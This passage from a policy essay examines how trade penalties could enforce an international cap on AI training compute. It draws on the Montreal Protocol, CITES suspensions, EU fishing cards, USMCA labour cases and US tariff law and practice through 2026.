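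The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, imports and exports. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 10,000 tonnes, imports 2,000 and exports 5,000 has consumed 7,000. If it exaggerates its exports to hide some consumption, its figures should not match the imports reported by the countries that supposedly bought the chemicals. This check works only if governments file their reports, and many were late. By August 1997, 113 countries had reported for 1995 and 38 had not.

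A state can avoid the trade ban without joining the treaty. UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's text on trade with non-members, allows members to trade with such a state if their annual meeting finds that it fully complies with the limits and it has submitted data showing this. An AI accord could copy this exemption for a country that dislikes the treaty but keeps to the cap, although the country's figures for training compute would be harder to check than records of chemical shipments.

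### Why countries joined

South Korea's decision to join the Montreal Protocol in 1992 is the best evidence that the treaty's trade ban mattered. Its production of the controlled chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient outside the treaty. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the ban threatened its access to American and European markets.

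The ban did much less to persuade the largest developing countries. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, and India and China said they would join only if they received enough money. In 1990, the members agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then grew quickly. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the money.

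The fund and the trade penalties probably reinforced each other. Once the fund had brought in India and China, countries still outside had fewer places to sell, much as in Nordhaus's climate club. By 1997, 163 countries had joined. The 24 that had not were home to about 120 million people and included no significant producer or consumer of the chemicals.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits the trade threat with changing countries' incentives, and stresses that members never had to carry it out. The bans were formally in force, but hardly any countries were left for them to apply to. He thinks outsiders believed the threat because members had their own reason to act on it. If members had kept buying CFCs from outsiders, production could have moved abroad, which economists call leakage, and members would have lost the business without protecting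 the ozone layer. Duncan Brack, who studied the treaty's trade provisions, found that the negotiators later disagreed about whether preventing leakage or attracting members had mattered more.

Leakage could also make MIRI's proposed ban on outsiders' AI services credible, because members' own companies would lose customers to outsiders without it. A tariff on an outsider's toys would not prevent leakage. The country imposing it might still keep it for the revenue or to protect its own toymakers, but neither motive depends much on whether the target is complying.

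Barrett doubts that the method would transfer easily to climate change. Harsher trade restrictions are usually less credible, and a blunt penalty that the target considers unfair may start a trade war. The ozone problem was also unusually favourable, because replacing CFCs was fairly cheap and their manufacturers were well placed to sell the substitutes. A company told to stop training larger models has no obvious substitute to sell. Even so, *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (Barrett et al., 2024) calls for narrow, binding agreements modelled on the Montreal Protocol.

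Some statistical evidence supports linking trade and ozone policy. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster when they liberalised trade. But ratification is easier to observe than compliance, and a country opening its economy may have been more willing to sign treaties in general.

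### Members that broke the rules

Barrett warns that if a penalty applies only to non-members, a country can escape it just by joining. When a member breaches the Montreal Protocol, its case goes to a committee of ten member states, which can gather information and make recommendations but cannot impose anything. The full meeting of members can then offer help, issue a caution or perhaps suspend some of the country's rights.

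The drafters wanted this procedure to be friendly. They assumed that most breaches came from a lack of money or administrative skill, as Chayes and Chayes would have expected, and that an accused government would become defensive. In the early cases, which included Latvia, Lithuania and Russia, the countries reported their own breaches, and members responded mainly by recommending financial aid. Members did agree in 1997 that a country still producing a chemical after its deadline could not export recycled supplies of it. They refused to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system.

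Russia produced large amounts and later changed its behaviour, but it faced threats of trade restrictions while receiving large payments to close its plants, so it is hard to tell which led it to comply. The same difficulty arises in explaining why India and China joined.

### A hidden breach found in the air

Under the treaty, CFC production should have ended worldwide by 2010. From 2013, however, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration noticed that the concentration of one of these gases, CFC-11, was falling more slowly than expected, which meant that someone was releasing more of it. They published the finding in 2018 and suspected a source in eastern Asia. A separate global network soon confirmed the rise in emissions, according to the science news service idw.

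In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) then looked for the source of the gas, using frequent readings from stations in South Korea and Japan. When polluted air reached a station, they used weather models to work out which regions it had crossed. They found that eastern mainland China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They could not locate the source of all the rest, because many parts of the world have no suitable station nearby.

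The standard error was 3,000 tonnes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 1% chance that emissions had not risen at all and about a 16% chance that the increase was below 4,000 tonnes. The estimate would be precise enough for a penalty triggered by any clear rise, but less suitable for one that grew with the tonnage.

The air readings could identify a region but not a factory. *Illegal CFC-11 production*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that had investigated Chinese foam makers, reports that Chinese authorities checked 19 companies. They found no CFCs at 12 and CFC-11 at one, while six remained under investigation. They also discovered two businesses producing CFCs. Unlike the foreign scientists, the Chinese officials had access to the sites.

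By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their pre-2013 level without any trade penalty. China was a member of the Montreal Protocol, so the treaty's ban on trade with non-members did not apply to it. Members would not consider punitive action until the findings about the emissions had been independently verified, according to Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions*. China was open to other pressure, because it had received money through the treaty and had a good record to protect. Part of the decline may also have been unrelated to the discovery of the emissions, since measurements of related chemicals suggest that production was already falling in 2017 or 2018.

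So outsiders can sometimes prove a hidden breach without entering the country. It helped greatly that CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for decades and spreads around the world, which carries the evidence beyond the violator's borders. A training run leaves no comparable trace. Even with CFC-11, about five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first published report. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but a state with a secretly trained model would have had five years to use it.

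### Trade suspensions under CITES

Trade penalties have been more common under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. When a country persistently fails to meet its obligations, the treaty's Standing Committee can recommend that other members stop trading with it in some or all listed species. *Enforcing CITES* (Sand, 2013) counts at least 43 states that had faced such a suspension since 1985. The original treaty did not provide for this penalty, which members developed through later resolutions.

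Many suspensions concern failures that are easy to see, such as a missing annual report or an inadequate law, and it is equally easy to see when a country has fixed them. CITES (2026) announced that members could resume commercial trade with Oman because the country had adopted the last legal measure it needed. Of the penalties in use, these suspensions are perhaps the best model for a surcharge on a state that fails to file a compute report or has no licensing law. Such a surcharge would need a small office to read documents more than a team of inspectors.

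CITES has a mixed record. Christina Voigt and John Scanlon counted 31 trade suspensions in force in early 2023, all against developing countries. They think compliance advanced much faster than it would have without the system, partly because of the threat of sanctions and partly because governments cared about their reputations. Yet close to half the members still lacked laws that fully met the treaty's requirements. Voigt and Scanlon's view deserves some weight because Scanlon used to run CITES, but it is a judgement by people close to the system rather than a measurement.

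Scanlon points out that nothing in the treaty's text obliges members to act on the committee's findings by suspending trade, and complains that recent cases have moved towards sanctions too quickly. The penalty also covers only trade in listed wildlife, which may be worth a great deal to one country and almost nothing to another.

### Taiwan's rhino horn

In the early 1990s, CITES officials criticised several places, including China and Taiwan, where shops sold rhino horn and tiger bone. The Pelly Amendment, a US law, lets the president ban imports from a country whose nationals undermine a wildlife treaty. In September 1993 the US interior secretary found that nationals of China and Taiwan were undermining CITES, and the CITES Standing Committee recommended that members consider bans. Clinton (1993), in *Message to the Congress on Rhinoceros and Tiger Trade*, then gave both until March 1994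 to show "measurable, verifiable, and substantial progress" or face import bans.

CITES and American delegations visited both places before the deadline. Clinton (1994), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Rhinoceros and Tiger Trade*, reported that China had gathered much of its stock, prosecuted traders and publicised new laws. Taiwan had located only a third of the stock that owners had registered in 1990, and its legislature had not passed the necessary amendments. Clinton banned wildlife imports from Taiwan but did not penalise China. The Standing Committee had noted China's progress "with satisfaction" but kept its recommendation against both in place.

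Outside findings therefore informed the decision but did not settle it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to Ban Taiwan's Wildlife Products* reported that Taiwan's premier called the ban selective. Clinton's account gives a reasonable ground for treating the two differently, but a target that resents the country imposing the penalty may not be convinced, even when a treaty committee has seen the same evidence.

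Clinton lifted the ban in June 1995. The US Fish and Wildlife Service's *Termination of the Pelly Amendment Certification of Taiwan* (1997) lists heavier penalties for illegal trade, better training and forensic work, and fewer rhino and tiger products on sale. Clinton had insisted beforehand that a new law would not be enough unless it reduced the trade, so officials had to check what shops were selling as well as what the law said.

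The US Fish and Wildlife Service's *Taiwan Helps Protect Endangered Species; Interior Secretary Removes Certification* (1996) quotes the interior secretary saying that sanctions for endangered species "work". But the American government was praising its own policy, and it had also sent experts and trained Taiwanese officials. The ban covered about $25 million of imports a year, roughly a thousandth of what Taiwan sold to the United States. Such a small loss is unlikely to have changed Taiwan's policy by itself. Embarrassment and fear of a wider ban, which the law allowed, may have mattered more.

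### Certifying a plan instead of conduct

CITES has also lifted a penalty before anyone could tell whether the penalized country's conduct had improved. The case concerned the totoaba, a large fish in the Gulf of California whose swim bladder sells for high prices in Asia. Illegal nets set for it also drown the vaquita, a porpoise with perhaps ten animals left. The Standing Committee gave Mexico until the end of February 2023 to produce an adequate plan for stopping the fishing.

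Mexico filed its plan a day early, but the plan lacked clear deadlines and milestones. So on 27 March, CITES's *Compliance action plan of Mexico on Totoaba (Totoaba macdonaldi)* (2023) recommended that members suspend all commercial trade with Mexico in listed species. A senior Mexican delegation arrived in Geneva the same day. Mexico sent a revised plan on 7 April, and CITES's *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2023) ended the suspension on 13 April, 17 days after it began.

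The timing leaves little doubt that the suspension got Mexico to rewrite its plan. It isn't evidence of any change in fishing, because Mexico only needed an adequate plan to have the suspension lifted. Mexico later announced that it had completed the plan's goals, according to SeafoodSource's *Mexican government claims it has completed goals for protecting endangered vaquita*. Rojas-Bracho and Taylor (2025), in *Actions Taken by Government of Mexico Remain Insufficient to Save the Vaquita*, dispute the high marks that CITES officials gave Mexico for carrying out the plan. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, accepts that Mexico has kept illegal nets out of the small core zone in recent years but says they are rampant outside it.

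A state accused of secret training could end a tariff in much the same way, by promising a new agency and a timetable. If a monitor is to certify that a state has fixed a violation, the parties have to decide whether a plan or a law is enough, or whether conduct at sea or in the data centre must change. Only the last standard requires the monitor to know much about hidden conduct.

### The European Union's fishing cards

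The European Union both investigates and penalises countries that tolerate illegal fishing. Since 2010 it has required other countries to certify that the fish their vessels send to Europe were caught legally. If the European Commission finds a country's controls too weak, it issues a formal warning, or yellow card, and negotiates over reforms. If the talks fail, the country receives a red card and EU countries refuse fish caught by its vessels.

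By mid-2024 the Commission had issued warnings to about 28 countries. The EU had gone on to impose bans on seven of them: Belize, Cambodia, Cameroon, Comoros, Guinea, Sri Lanka, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. It had since lifted the bans on Belize, Guinea and Sri Lanka, and withdrawn more than a dozen warnings. Most warned countries never faced a ban, which fits Drezner's finding that targets concede mainly at the threat stage. But some reforms did not last, and Ghana and Panama each received a second warning a few years after the first was withdrawn.

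Thailand shows how a warning can work. After it received one in 2015, it rewrote its fisheries law, fitted larger vessels with tracking devices and set up inspections at ports. The Commission's officials visited repeatedly before it withdrew the warning in January 2019. In 2024, Thailand's lower house gave initial approval to bills that would loosen parts of the law.

The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the cards had led to useful reforms in most of the countries concerned. It is much less clear how far illegal fishing fell, because nobody has a reliable count of illegal catches before and after a card. Assessments mostly look at laws, patrols and tracking devices instead. A country can also send its fish to a less demanding market, which keeps the illegal catch out of Europe without stopping the fishing.

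The European Commission's fishing cards are a useful exception among these cases because the party that imposes the trade penalty also does the monitoring. The Commission can visit ports and read records only with the target country's permission, but a country that wants to keep selling to Europe has a strong reason to give it. An AI tariff might secure access in the same way, at least from a middle-sized exporter. The United States or China would be much less likely to grant access to sensitive data centres in return for relief from a surcharge. The Commission had also never issued a card to China, which has the world's largest long-distance fishing fleet, so even a professional monitor may avoid penalising the strongest countries.

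### One factory, or a whole country's labour law

Two American labour disputes show how much depends on what the complaining government has to prove. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) includes a rapid procedure for single workplaces. If the United States believes in good faith that a Mexican factory has denied its workers the right to organise, it asks Mexico to investigate and report within 45 days. If the governments disagree about the result, a panel of labour experts can examine the case and ask to visit the site. Meanwhile, American customs can delay setting the final duty on the factory's goods.

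The first major case began in May 2021, when the United States asked for a review of a General Motors plant in Silao. Mexican labour officials had halted a vote on the workers' contract there after finding destroyed ballots. The two governments agreed on a new vote with outside observers. Workers rejected the old contract in August and elected an independent union the following February. General Motors had a lot to lose because the plant made pickup trucks, which are subject to a 25% American duty without the agreement's tariff preference.

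By the end of 2024, the United States had used the procedure more than 30 times, and most cases ended in a plan to fix the problem, without a final penalty. The procedure did not always help workers. Those at a car-parts factory in Piedras Negras lost their jobs when it closed in 2023 before completing its plan. The trade penalty was also only one cause of the Silao result. Mexico had already passed a labour reform that required such votes, and its own inspectors had found the fraud.

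In 2008, American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws, in breach of its trade agreement with the United States. The United States spent years in talks, and an arbitration panel did not rule until 2017. The United States had to prove that Guatemala had failed to enforce its laws through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction, and in a way that affected trade.

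The panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting 74 workers at eight workplaces. But it held that the failures affected trade only if they gave employers some competitive advantage, and it found enough evidence of that for only one employer. One case did not amount to a recurring course of inaction, so the United States lost and Guatemala owed nothing.

Each extra element a complainant must prove lowers its chance of winning. Suppose a complainant with a good case has a 70% chance of proving any one element. If it must prove three and the chances are independent, it has only a 34% chance of winning. The USMCA's negotiators learned from the Guatemala case and reversed part of the burden of proof. In ordinary labour disputes under that agreement, a panel presumes that a violation affects trade unless the accused government shows otherwise.

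An AI accord could repeat the mistake of the Guatemala case by requiring proof that a training run above the cap had created a danger or a commercial advantage. Treating any run above the cap as a breach in itself would be simpler. The accord could also follow the USMCA in focusing on a single site, and penalise the company responsible instead of unrelated exporters. This might be harder with a secret data centre, though, because Mexican inspectors could enter the factory and its trucks had to cross a border, while a secret data centre might be closed to inspectors and send nothing through customs.

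### How much the penalty added

The penalty's own effect is easiest to see where the required conduct was visible and the government responded quickly. Mexico rewrote its totoaba plan within two weeks of the suspension. South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol when its electronics exports were at risk, although it also stood to gain technical help. Neither penalty depended on discovering something the government had hidden.

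The CFC-11 case comes closest to the reverse, with a capable monitor and no penalty. The cheating declined anyway, so good evidence and publicity may sometimes be enough. But the cheats seem to have been private companies, and their government had little to lose by closing them down. If Beijing had ordered the production for national security reasons, it might simply have denied what the readings from South Korea and Japan showed. A secret training run could resemble either case, depending on whether the government knew about it.

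The cases of Taiwan, the fishing cards and the Silao plant all combined findings and penalties with help or with local reforms already under way. Isolating the effect of the penalty would require similar countries that faced the same findings without it. China and Taiwan in 1994 are only a partial match, because Clinton spared China for having already done more. China had also made that progress under the same threat of a ban, so comparing the two after April 1994 would miss whatever the threat had achieved before then.

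## Whether a tariff threat is carried out and lifted as promised

With a conditional tariff, the sender promises to impose a surcharge after a breach and not to impose it on a state that complies. If the target doubts either promise, it has less reason to keep the accord. The United States tested both promises repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and it imposed tariffs more reliably than it spared governments that had done what it asked.

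### The Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026

Most of the tariff threats made in 2025 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. This law lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" or "prohibit" imports immediately, without an investigation or a vote. It would have been the obvious basis for an AI surcharge.

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the law does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. The government had argued that a president who can ban imports can also take the milder step of taxing them. The Court answered that tariffs differ from the law's other powers "in kind, not degree".

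The president still has the power to ban imports. In principle, a president could declare an emergency over a rival's secret training run and ban imports of all its toys, but could not put a 10% duty on them. This is a problem for an AI accord, because few governments would believe a threat to ban a major partner's goods over a late compute report.

The ruling also removed several conditional tariffs at once. Trump had used the emergency law against countries that dealt with Venezuela, Russia, Iran or Cuba. His order threatening tariffs on any country that supplied oil to Cuba was three weeks old when the ruling undid it, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. A target that expects the courts to strike down a tariff may wait for them to do so instead of complying.

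### What the remaining laws allow

In peacetime, the president can impose a tariff only if a law authorizes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs* (2026) describes the main laws still available. The 50% limit in the last row comes from Global Trade Alert's *US Tariff Statute Reference Guide*.

| Law | Finding needed | Investigation | Highest rate | Duration |
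|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122 (1974) | The United States has a serious international payments problem | None | 15% | 150 days, unless Congress extends it |
| Section 232 (1962) | Imports of a product threaten national security | Commerce Department, up to 270 days | No limit | No limit |
| Section 301 (1974) | A country violates a trade agreement, or its unfair conduct burdens American commerce | US Trade Representative, with public comments | No limit | Four years, renewable |
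| Section 338 (1930) | A country discriminates against American commerce | None required | 50% | No fixed limit |

Section 122 is nearly useless for enforcing an AI accord. It addresses balance-of-payments problems, not foreign training runs, and the president must generally apply the surcharge to all countries alike. Section 338 fits little better, since it targets countries that treat American goods worse than those of other countries, and exceeding a cap on training compute does not do that. No president had imposed a tariff under Section 338 by March 2026.

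Section 232 contains something close to a snapback. If the president responds to a finding that imports threaten national security by negotiating an agreement, and the other country does not carry it out, he can take further action against those imports. The law sets no deadline for this, and Trump's 2025 tariffs on cars relied on an investigation that had ended about six years earlier.

But the agreement has to deal with imports that threaten security, and the danger from secret training arises in a foreign data centre. Officials could try to tie compute reports to an agreement on chip imports, because the United States already has Section 232 tariffs on semiconductors. Courts have let presidents raise such tariffs long after the original investigation if they pursue the same goal, and allowed the doubling of the duty on Turkish steel in 2018. But punishing a training run looks like a different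 goal from protecting American chipmakers. A new investigation could take 375 days to produce a tariff if officials used all the time the law allows.

### Section 301 as the basis for an AI surcharge

Section 301 is the best fit. Under one of its two routes, the US Trade Representative (USTR) must generally act when a country violates a trade agreement. If the next trade deal between Washington and Beijing required quarterly compute reports, a surcharge for a missing report would therefore have a fairly solid legal basis.

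Without a trade agreement, the USTR would have to find that the target's conduct was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. Officials might argue that a company training above the cap competes unfairly with American companies that obey it. A broad reading of these requirements has some precedent. In December 2025 the USTR scheduled tariffs on Nicaragua, starting in January 2027, over labour rights, human rights and the rule of law. No court has considered whether the same reasoning could cover AI training.

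Courts can review a Section 301 tariff and strike it down if the US Trade Representative (USTR) lacks "substantial evidence" for it. The USTR could easily show that a country missed a filing date. But if it knew of a secret training run only from intercepted messages, it would have to publish intelligence, persuade judges to rely on it in private, or risk losing the case.

Two investigations that began in March 2026 show how long the process can take. One concerned 60 economies that, according to the USTR, fail to keep out goods made with forced labour. The USTR proposed tariffs on 2 June, and they took effect on 24 July, about four and a half months after the investigation began. The other concerned excess manufacturing capacity. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that the USTR announced its findings against 14 economies on 25 November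 and is taking comments until 5 January 2027. No tariff from that investigation had taken effect by early December.

The USTR could impose an AI surcharge faster if it completed the investigation beforehand. It did something similar with Chinese semiconductors, completing its investigation in 2025 and scheduling a tariff for June 2027 at a rate to be announced later. It can also raise an existing Section 301 tariff without a new investigation. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Section 301 Tariffs* (2026). This power would help a sender respond to a breach, but it also leaves a target with little legal protection against a later increase.

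### A law written for the accord

The USTR could use Section 301 without new legislation. But a dedicated law could specify the duty, the filing date and the rate, and would leave importers much less to challenge in court.

The United States had a law like this in 1890. It let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides enter free of duty, and told the president to end the exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Importers objected that Congress had handed its taxing power to the president. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1892 because Congress had set the condition and the consequence, and the president only had to decide whether the condition had been met. President Benjamin Harrison soon restored the duties on goods from Colombia, Haiti and Venezuela.

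The modern obstacle is more political than constitutional. In September 2026, Congress required tariffs on large buyers of Russian oil but let Trump waive them, which he did. Some members instead want to make the president get Congress's approval for new tariffs. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, so a law that adds an automatic tariff would need votes from people who have spent two years trying to restrain tariffs.

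### Which threats Trump carried out

Trump announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April 2025, paused the higher rates a week later for every country except China, and put most of them into force in August. He also made many narrower threats. The following six were all public and had fairly clear causes.

| Target and date | Threat | Complaint | What Trump did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, January 2025 | 25%, rising to 50% | It turned back deportation flights | Dropped it the same day, after Colombia agreed to take them |
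| European Union, May 2025 | 50% | Trade talks were slow | Postponed it, then settled for 15% in July |
| Brazil, July 2025 | 50% | It was prosecuting former president Jair Bolsonaro | Imposed it in August, with many exemptions |
| China, October 2025 | An extra 100% | New export controls on rare earths | Dropped it after China suspended the controls for a year |
| Canada, October 2025 | An extra 10% | Ontario ran a television advertisement against tariffs | Never imposed it |
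| Eight European countries, January 2026 | 10%, rising to 25% | They opposed an American purchase of Greenland | Dropped it four days later, without a sale |

A tariff threat can be dropped because it worked, as it was after Colombia gave way completely and China gave way in part. The tariff threat over Greenland was dropped even though Denmark conceded nothing on the sale of the island.

Trump imposed tariffs on several governments that refused him, including Brazil, and the fentanyl and Russian oil tariffs are further evidence that he carries out such threats. A Brazilian court convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025 despite the tariff. The Supreme Court's ruling did not end the pressure on Brazil, since a Section 301 action against the country was in place by November 2026, when the USTR (2026) asked for comments on changing the action. So q, the chance that the sender acts after finding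 a breach, was clearly higher in these cases than in the Phase One case, when Washington saw China miss its purchase targets and added no tariff.

The record is weaker with China, the target that matters most for AI, because Trump imposed steep tariffs but could not keep them that high for long. In April 2025 he raised the year's new duties on Chinese goods to 145%. China retaliated, and a month later he cut the duties to 30% in a mutual truce, although China had not met his main demands.

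Trump was also hard to predict. After the Supreme Court's ruling, he announced a 10% global tariff under Section 122, said the next day that it would be 15%, and then left it at 10% (Weisel 2026, *How Middle Powers Are Responding to Trump's Tariff Shifts*). All these disputes concerned publicly visible conduct, so they provide no evidence of how the United States would act on an uncertain report of secret training.

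### Governments that complied and still paid

A country can change its condition for lowering a tariff after the other side has met it, as the United States did with South Korea. In November 2025, the United States agreed to lower its tariff on South Korean cars to 15% once Seoul submitted a bill to parliament to carry out its promised $350 billion of investment in America. Seoul submitted the bill that month, and Washington lowered the tariff. On 26 January 2026, Trump said he would put it back to 25%, along with the general tariff on South Korean goods, because parliament had not yet passed the bill. The Americans had some reason to be impatient, but they had agreed to lower the tariff when the bill was submitted, not when it passed.

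Trump had issued no order to carry out that threat when the Supreme Court ruled the following month. The equivalent in an AI accord would be to lift a surcharge when a government introduces a licensing bill, then threaten to restore it because the bill is still in committee. The parties could avoid this by writing down which event ends the surcharge and any further steps required, with their deadlines.

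The forced-labour tariffs are a more general example. The USTR found that all 60 economies fell short. Six, including Canada, Mexico and the European Union, already banned imports of goods made with forced labour, but the USTR judged that they did not enforce the ban effectively. It proposed a 10% tariff for these six, seven others that had made commitments in trade agreements, and the United Kingdom. It proposed 12.5% for the remaining 46.

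A government that had passed the ban would therefore still face four-fifths of the full rate. If an AI accord worked this way, a state that reported its compute would face a 10% tariff instead of the 12.5% for refusing, so it would gain very little by reporting.

The final tariffs kept the same two rates, according to Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*. Australia's trade minister called them "completely unjustified", according to AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026). Australia has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2005. In October, small businesses were still asking the US Court of International Trade to strike the tariffs down, arguing that the USTR's report does not meet the law's requirements, according to Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*.

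Tariffs on compliant states can greatly weaken deterrence. Suppose a surcharge would cost the target $20 billion a year, and the sender, which is certain to notice an open breach, imposes it after 80% of such breaches and never otherwise. Complying then saves the target an average of $16 billion a year. If 60% of compliant states end up paying an equally costly tariff for some other reason, while violators never pay both tariffs, the average saving falls to $4 billion.

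A tariff that everybody pays on top of the AI surcharge would not change the incentive to comply, because it would cost the complier and the violator the same. But the incentive disappears when the target expects that meeting one demand will lead to another. Weisel, a former American trade negotiator, writes that other governments find it untenable to be "held hostage indefinitely to shifting U.S. demands."

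The tariffs proposed in November 2026, however, mostly respect earlier bargains. The rate for the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan is 15%, in line with the ceilings in their deals, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). Even the proposal for China is less of a reversal than The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) suggests in presenting it as a quick turn after the Shenzhen meeting. Newsroom America notes that the 20% ceiling matches the rate in the October 2025 truce, and that goods on the two countries' list for tariff cuts would be exempt. But China Money Network reports that the rate could rise depending on the talks.

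Three of the proposed tariff rates explicitly depend on whether the country signs a trade agreement. Vietnam's rate would be up to 35% without an agreement and 20% with one. India's would fall from 25% to 17%, and Singapore's from 20% to 10%. An AI accord could use the same structure to attract members. But the formal complaint against these countries is about factory capacity, and signing would lower the tariff whether or not any factory closed. Singapore also faces a proposed tariff even though its free trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2004, was supposed to remove tariffs on its goods.

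The worst precedent for a promise to spare states that comply involves sanctions rather than tariffs. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. American officials objected that the deal covered too little and expired too soon, which may be a fair criticism, but Iran had not agreed to more.

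### Tariffs against technology rules

An AI accord would require governments to limit AI developers, but American tariff threats have recently pushed governments to put fewer limits on technology companies.

The main dispute has been over digital services taxes, which many countries charge on the local revenue of large online companies, most of them American. In 2019 and 2020 the USTR investigated 11 countries' taxes and proposed tariffs on some of those countries, but never imposed any. Trump revived the issue in February 2025, when he told officials to consider tariffs in response to such taxes and to other rules that burden American technology companies. That August he threatened to raise tariffs and limit chip exports to countries that kept such taxes or rules.

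Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on 27 June 2025 over its digital services tax. Canada withdrew the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, while Britain and France kept theirs. The talks resumed, but Trump's increase in the fentanyl surcharge on Canada took effect on 1 August, so Canadian exporters were worse off even though their government had met one of his demands.

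The European Union also kept its rules on online platforms and continued to fine American companies under those rules and its competition law. In December 2025 the USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in response and named several possible targets, including Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

None of this rules out the United States as a sender. A government can oppose a tax that falls mainly on its own companies and still want a cap on training that binds everybody. But other governments could reasonably ask whether an American AI surcharge was meant to prevent dangerous training or to protect American developers. They might also hesitate to enforce the accord against an American company. If a European regulator fined one for exceeding the cap, Washington might treat the fine as another attack on its technology industry and respond with tariffs.

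### World trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to raise duties above a fixed maximum for each product, known as the bound rate. They have also promised to treat all members the same, apart from exceptions such as free trade agreements. A 10% surcharge on toys from one member would break both promises if the country imposing it had bound its duty on toys at zero, as the United States has for most toys.

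The sender would then need a WTO exception, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. In a dispute over shrimp, WTO judges in 2001 accepted an American import ban that depended on whether the exporting country protected sea turtles from fishing nets. But the shrimp boats were catching the turtles, whereas a tariff on toys, for example, would fall on factories that have nothing to do with AI training.

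The security exception is broader, but the relevant part covers only wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each state may judge this for itself. WTO panels have rejected that argument since 2019, and in 2022 they ruled against the security defence for Trump's first tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no such emergency. A secret training run that produced a dangerous model might count as an emergency, but a late report surely would not.

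A WTO ruling against the United States might change little in practice. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the ruling is then not binding because no one can hear the appeal. The United States appealed in this way after a panel found in 2020 that its Section 301 tariffs on China broke WTO rules, and it kept the tariffs in place.

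The parties to an AI accord could reduce the legal problem by agreeing not to challenge surcharges that follow its terms. That agreement would not bind countries outside the accord. WTO members could grant a waiver for surcharges on those countries, as they did in 2003 for a ban on trade in rough diamonds with countries outside a scheme against conflict diamonds. But members normally decide by consensus, so a large country facing the surcharges could probably block a waiver.

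### Automatic schedules and official discretion

An automatic schedule makes the threat firmer but also repeats every false alarm. The experience of 2025 and 2026 adds some practical lessons.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in the Iran nuclear agreement in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned a month later even though Russia and China opposed them. But a government had to decide to start the process, and by the time these three did, Iran had been exceeding the agreed limits for about six years.

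An automatic end date protects a compliant state only if the state imposing the tariff also promises not to replace it. The Section 122 tariff expired at its legal limit of 150 days, but Trump replaced it the same day with the forced-labour tariffs, so most importers still had to pay a duty. An AI accord could include such a promise by capping tariffs on members for as long as they complied. The European and Japanese deals set a similar ceiling on most American tariffs, whatever the reason for them.

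For a missing report, the tariff schedule could start low and rise every month. Suppose a 25% surcharge costs the target $20 billion a year and smaller rates cost proportionately less. A 2% surcharge would then cost about $130 million a month, compared with about $1.7 billion at 25%, so the target would lose relatively little if its officials had merely lost the report. If the state kept refusing to report, the rate would keep rising without anyone in the sender's government having to announce a new confrontation.

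A suspected secret training run needs more judgement, so the schedule could automatically start an inquiry with a fixed deadline and leave the tariff decision until the end. Officials should probably also be able to waive a tariff, but each waiver could expire after 90 days unless they renewed it and published their reasons. Trump's waiver for buyers of Russian oil, by contrast, continues unless he ends it.

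### The European Union and China as senders

The European Union has a large enough market to be the sender of a tariff threat. It imported more than €500 billion of goods from China in 2024, somewhat more than the United States did. It can also write a schedule of tariff increases into law, as it did in June 2025 with duties on Russian and Belarusian fertiliser that began at €40 to €45 a tonne and will reach €315 to €430 in 2028. That law took about five months from proposal to adoption. A tariff needs the support of the European Parliament and 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the population, whereas sanctions need every government to agree.

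The EU has no existing power to impose tariffs for a breach of an AI agreement. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows tariffs against a country that uses trade pressure to change European policy. A secret training run would not meet that condition, so the EU would need a new law or a trade agreement that included the AI obligations.

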